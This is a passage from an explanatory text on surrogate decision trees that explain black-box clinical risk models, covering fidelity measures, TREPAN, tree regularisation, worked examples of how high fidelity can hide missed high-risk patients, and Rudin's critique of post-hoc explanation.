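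Fixed rules avoid most of the risk. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025), language models wrote a rule-based program that turned structured facts into sentences. Six experts checked 100 of its outputs and found no invented facts, whereas a language model that wrote the sentences directly added unsupported facts in 5% of cases. Both left out information in 6% of cases. The facts were not medical, but the approach suits a small tree because a tree with eight leaves needs only eight explanations, and a doctor can check them all before patients see them.

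## How a tree is used to explain another risk model

The trees discussed so far make the predictions that they explain. A developer who wants the accuracy of a random forest or a neural network can use that model and fit a tree to its predictions to explain them. This is called a surrogate tree. It looks like any other tree, but the patient's risk comes from the other model. Tracing a path through the surrogate therefore doesn't reproduce the calculation behind the patient's prediction, and may lead to a different risk estimate.

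### Fitting a tree to a model's answers

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect patient records, or simulate them.
2. Run each record through the model and note the label or risk it gives.
3. Grow a tree that predicts the model's outputs, ignoring what happened to the patients.
4. Run new records through both and count how often they agree.

The share of records on which they agree is the tree's fidelity:

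fidelity = (1/n) × Σ 1[T(x_i) = f(x_i)]

Here n is the number of records, T(x_i) is the tree's label for record i, f(x_i) is the model's label, and 1[...] is 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. CART can do the third step unchanged, but p in the Gini formula is now the share of patients the model labels high risk. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that developers can reuse the methods for finding optimal trees in the same way.

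Fidelity is separate from accuracy. *Differential Diagnosis of Parotid Tumors on Ultrasound*, a study from March 2026, illustrates the difference with trees that each copy one examiner's judgements of whether salivary gland tumours are benign or malignant. It measures fidelity against the examiner's labels and accuracy against laboratory examination of the tissue. A tree that copied a poor examiner perfectly would have 100% fidelity but repeat all of that examiner's mistakes.

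The number at a leaf also means something different in a surrogate tree. *ReasonX* (2026) points out that the leaf's confidence is the estimated probability that the other model gives the same label. Suppose 100 patients reach a leaf, the model labels 90 of them high risk, and 35 have the event. The leaf's confidence is 90%, but the patients' risk is 35%. A patient who saw "high risk, 90%" would probably read 90% as their chance of having the event.

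### TREPAN

An ordinary tree runs short of data towards the bottom, because every split divides the remaining patients. A surrogate tree can avoid this, because the developer can generate as many extra cases as needed and use the original model to label them. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, applied this idea in TREPAN, an algorithm that fits a tree to a neural network. Before choosing a split, TREPAN uses at least 1,000 cases that satisfy all the earlier conditions on the path, generating some if there are too few in the training data. It draws each feature separately from the values seen in training, so some generated patients may have combinations of values that never occur in real patients.

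TREPAN also chooses where to grow next. It expands the node with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the node. A node that receives 30% of cases with 90% fidelity scores 0.03. One that receives 10% with 60% fidelity scores 0.04, so TREPAN would split that one first. Its questions can take the form "does the patient have at least two of these three features?", which makes the tree shorter but each question harder.

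Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets, including 303 heart disease records. On those records, the TREPAN tree agreed with the network it was explaining on 94.1% of test cases, so they differed on about 18 patients. The network was 84.5% accurate and the TREPAN tree 81.8%. A tree grown directly from the outcomes by C4.5, a method similar to CART, was 71.0% accurate. The TREPAN tree had fewer questions on average than the C4.5 tree, 11.8 against 17.5, but slightly more conditions in total.

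A hospital could also discard the network and use the extracted tree to make the predictions. The tree's paths would then describe the actual calculation, and its fidelity to the network would no longer matter.

### A diabetes model and its surrogate

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, developed a later version that works with any kind of model. It groups the training patients into clusters and generates new cases from those clusters, which preserves some of the relationships between features. They usually measured fidelity with the F1 score. For high-risk labels, this is

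F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

where a is the number of patients whom both the tree and the model call high risk, b is the number whom only the model does, and c is the number whom only the tree does. For a random forest trained on prostate cancer records, their tree scored 0.90 and a CART surrogate 0.82. For one trained on breast cancer records, the scores were closer, at 0.957 and 0.945.

The main example was a forest that predicted type 2 diabetes from diagnoses, medication and demographic details. The forest was weak, with an F1 score of 0.24 against the true outcomes. About 12% of the patients had diabetes, so a rule that called everyone high risk would score 0.21. There is little value in explaining a model this weak, even if the surrogate reproduces its predictions faithfully.

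Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning to answer questions about the forest, using either a surrogate tree with 31 nodes or a shorter list of rules. The students did significantly better with the tree. When asked which conditions mattered for a group of patients, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the list. To answer correctly with the list, they had to notice that only the first three lines applied. The researchers also checked four of the tree's answers against the forest, and all four matched. The study supports using trees as a tool for data scientists, but it did not test how well patients or doctors understand them.

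Strangely, the tree also labelled patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor in the past year, and that the doctor might have advised them on preventing diabetes. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no previous visits did have a higher risk than those with one. If the physician was right, care had lowered the risk of the patients with unrelated diagnoses, as it had for the pneumonia patients with asthma.

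### Training a network so that a tree can imitate it

TREPAN and its successors accept the model as it is. Tree regularisation, introduced in *Beyond Sparsity* (2017), changes the model to make it easier to imitate. It trains a neural network to minimise

prediction error + λ × average path length

where the path length is that of a tree fitted to the network's own predictions, and λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a shorter path. Training a network requires knowing how a small change in its weights would alter this total. The path length gives no such information, because it comes from fitting a separate tree, so a second, smaller network learns to estimate it.

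The method's medical tests used records of patients with sepsis and HIV. In both, small trees imitated networks trained with the penalty better than they imitated networks trained with standard penalties, and the penalty did not reduce predictive power. Fidelity was 81% for deaths in hospital among the sepsis patients, so the tree disagreed with the network on almost one in five of these predictions, even after training designed to make imitation easy. Fidelity reached 93% for other outcomes. A follow-up, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019), allows a separate small tree for each of several predefined groups, for cases where one tree describes the network poorly.

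Schaaf and colleagues obtained satisfactory results with tree regularisation only on three small datasets, the largest with 569 records, and training took 30 to 70 times as long as with their own, simpler penalty. Their penalty pushes a network towards few connections that overlap little, so that the network's boundaries resemble a tree's cut-offs. On 100,000 hospital records, it raised the tree's fidelity to the network from 81% to at least 92%.

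Surrogate trees can closely match their networks and still disagree with one another. In one setting on the same records, Schaaf and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting points. The trees matched their own networks on 98% of test cases, but all ten trees gave the same answer on only 59%. Surrogates are therefore affected by the instability of the model as well as that of trees.

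### What 95% fidelity can hide

Suppose a model labels 60 of 1,000 patients high risk, and a surrogate tree has a fidelity of 95%. The two disagree on 50 patients, who could be almost anyone:

| Surrogate | Both say high risk | Only the model does | Only the tree does | Fidelity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No splits, everyone low risk | 0 | 60 | 0 | 94% | 0 |
| Tree 1 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0.29 |
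| Tree 2 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 95% | 0.62 |

Tree 1 misses 50 of the 60 patients whom the model labels high risk, and these patients are the most likely to ask for an explanation. Like accuracy, overall fidelity can be misleading when few patients are high risk. Tree 1's fidelity is only one percentage point higher than that of a tree with no splits. Developers should at least make this comparison and report agreement separately for the patients the model labels high risk.

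A recent clinical surrogate tree does no better than a tree with no splits, which gives every patient the same prediction. In *Risk factors and a predictive model for steinstrasse formation*, Çoban, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) studied children who had shock-wave treatment for kidney stones. Steinstrasse is a complication in which stone fragments block the tube from the kidney to the bladder. Their best model, an XGBoost ensemble of boosted trees, found nine of the ten cases among 122 patients at a second hospital, with one false alarm. They then fitted a surrogate tree with 13 leaves and reported 84.4% fidelity.

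The researchers analysed the model's explanations on 122 patients, and 84.4% corresponds to 103 of them. XGBoost labelled only ten of the 122 high risk, so a rule that called every child low risk would have agreed with it on 112, or 92%. If the 84.4% does refer to these patients, the tree and XGBoost disagreed about 19 of them, and only the tree called at least nine of those 19 high risk.

One of the surrogate tree's rules gives a 50% risk based on six patients, with a Wilson interval from 19% to 81%. The cut-offs are in standardised units, such as an age above −0.52, which a doctor cannot use without knowing the average and spread of ages in the data. Çoban and colleagues nevertheless describe the rules as "suitable for bedside application". The surrogate had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.949 for XGBoost, 0.912 for logistic regression and 0.839 for a tree trained directly on the outcomes.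 A hospital that wanted a simpler model than XGBoost would have lost less accuracy with logistic regression than with the surrogate.

*Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF*, published in August 2026, also offers surrogate trees for use at the bedside. HFpEF is a type of heart failure in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood with each beat. The researchers modelled how much individual patients in four drug trials would benefit from treatment, then fitted a tree of depth three to each model. The trees agreed with the models for 78% to 82% of patients and captured 54% to 67% of the variation in predicted benefit. The paper calls high fidelity vital, but about one patient in five would get a different answer from the tree than from the model. The trees might still be useful, but they would need to be tested separately against patients' outcomes.

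### Whether an imitation can explain

Wanyonyi, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced machine learning and hybrid ensemble approaches for Coronary Heart Disease prediction*, say that a surrogate tree for their ensemble increases clinicians' trust. Rudin would see this as a danger. She argues that explanations of this kind "must be wrong" somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would make the original model unnecessary. If the tree agrees with the original model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, and a reader who can't tell which ones has little reason to trust any of them. Anyone looking for faults must also check two models instead of one.

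Trees usually imitate other models imperfectly, but they can reproduce some models exactly. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that any random forest or boosted ensemble can be converted into the smallest single tree that makes identical predictions. This fits Rudin's argument, because such a tree could replace the ensemble. But even the smallest identical tree may be far too large to read, and just checking whether a given tree matches an ensemble is NP-hard.

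Rudin's stronger point is that two models can make the same predictions from different variables. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores from COMPAS, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. The same problem could arise with a heart failure model that used creatinine but not urea nitrogen. Because both reflect kidney function, a surrogate tree might split on urea nitrogen and still match most of the model's predictions. A doctor relying on the tree would then name the wrong blood test as the reason for a prediction. Fidelity would not reveal this error because it measures only how closely the predictions match.

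A surrogate can also miss what makes the original model worth using. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied neural networks that predict numbers and found that simpler surrogates could closely match a network's predictions without reproducing its advantage in accuracy. In several cases, the surrogates predicted worse than linear models trained directly on the data.

The best reply to Rudin is that a rough overview can be useful to someone who knows its error and can check what it suggests. Bastani and colleagues first suspected the nail infection pattern from the tree, then confirmed it in the forest and in the patients' records. Rudin allows this kind of work but would call the results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

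The reply is much less convincing when the reader is a patient, who cannot check the explanation. A developer can compare the tree's label for that patient with the model's and withhold the tree's path if they differ, which removes the most obvious errors. When the labels match, the path may still give factors that didn't produce the model's prediction. A surrogate is therefore better suited to auditing a model than to telling one person why their risk is high.

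### The least accurate leaf

An average can also hide a bad leaf in a tree that makes its own predictions. Nemecek and colleagues therefore propose judging a tree by its leaf accuracy, the accuracy of its worst leaf:

A(T) = the minimum, over all leaves, of the share of patients whose outcome matches the leaf's label

They train shallow trees to make the accuracy of the worst leaf as high as possible. On one dataset, a tree trained this way had similar overall accuracy to a CART tree, but its worst leaf was right for 86.5% of the test cases that reached it, compared with 57.1% for the CART tree. Across a set of benchmark datasets, the method raised the worst leaf's accuracy by about seven percentage points on average. The worst leaf can still be wrong often. In their tree for the COMPAS records, one leaf predicts that people under 23 with up to three previous offences will reoffend, and this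 was wrong for 40% of the test cases in that leaf.

The measure suits trees that give only a label. When trees give a risk, it can favour the less informative one, as pruning by classification error does. In the invented tree, the age split lowers the minimum from 80% to 65%. The method of Nemecek and colleagues would undo this split, merging the two leaves because they have the same label.

A developer could apply the same idea to a surrogate by finding the leaf with the lowest fidelity. Suppose Trees 1 and 2 above each have one high-risk leaf and one low-risk leaf. The lowest fidelity in any leaf is 95% for Tree 1 and 57% for Tree 2, so Tree 1 looks far better, even though its low-risk leaf of 990 people includes 50 of the model's 60 high-risk patients. A reader can use leaf fidelity to judge how far to rely on the label they have reached, but needs a separate count of the model's high-risk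 patients to see how many the tree has put in the wrong leaf.
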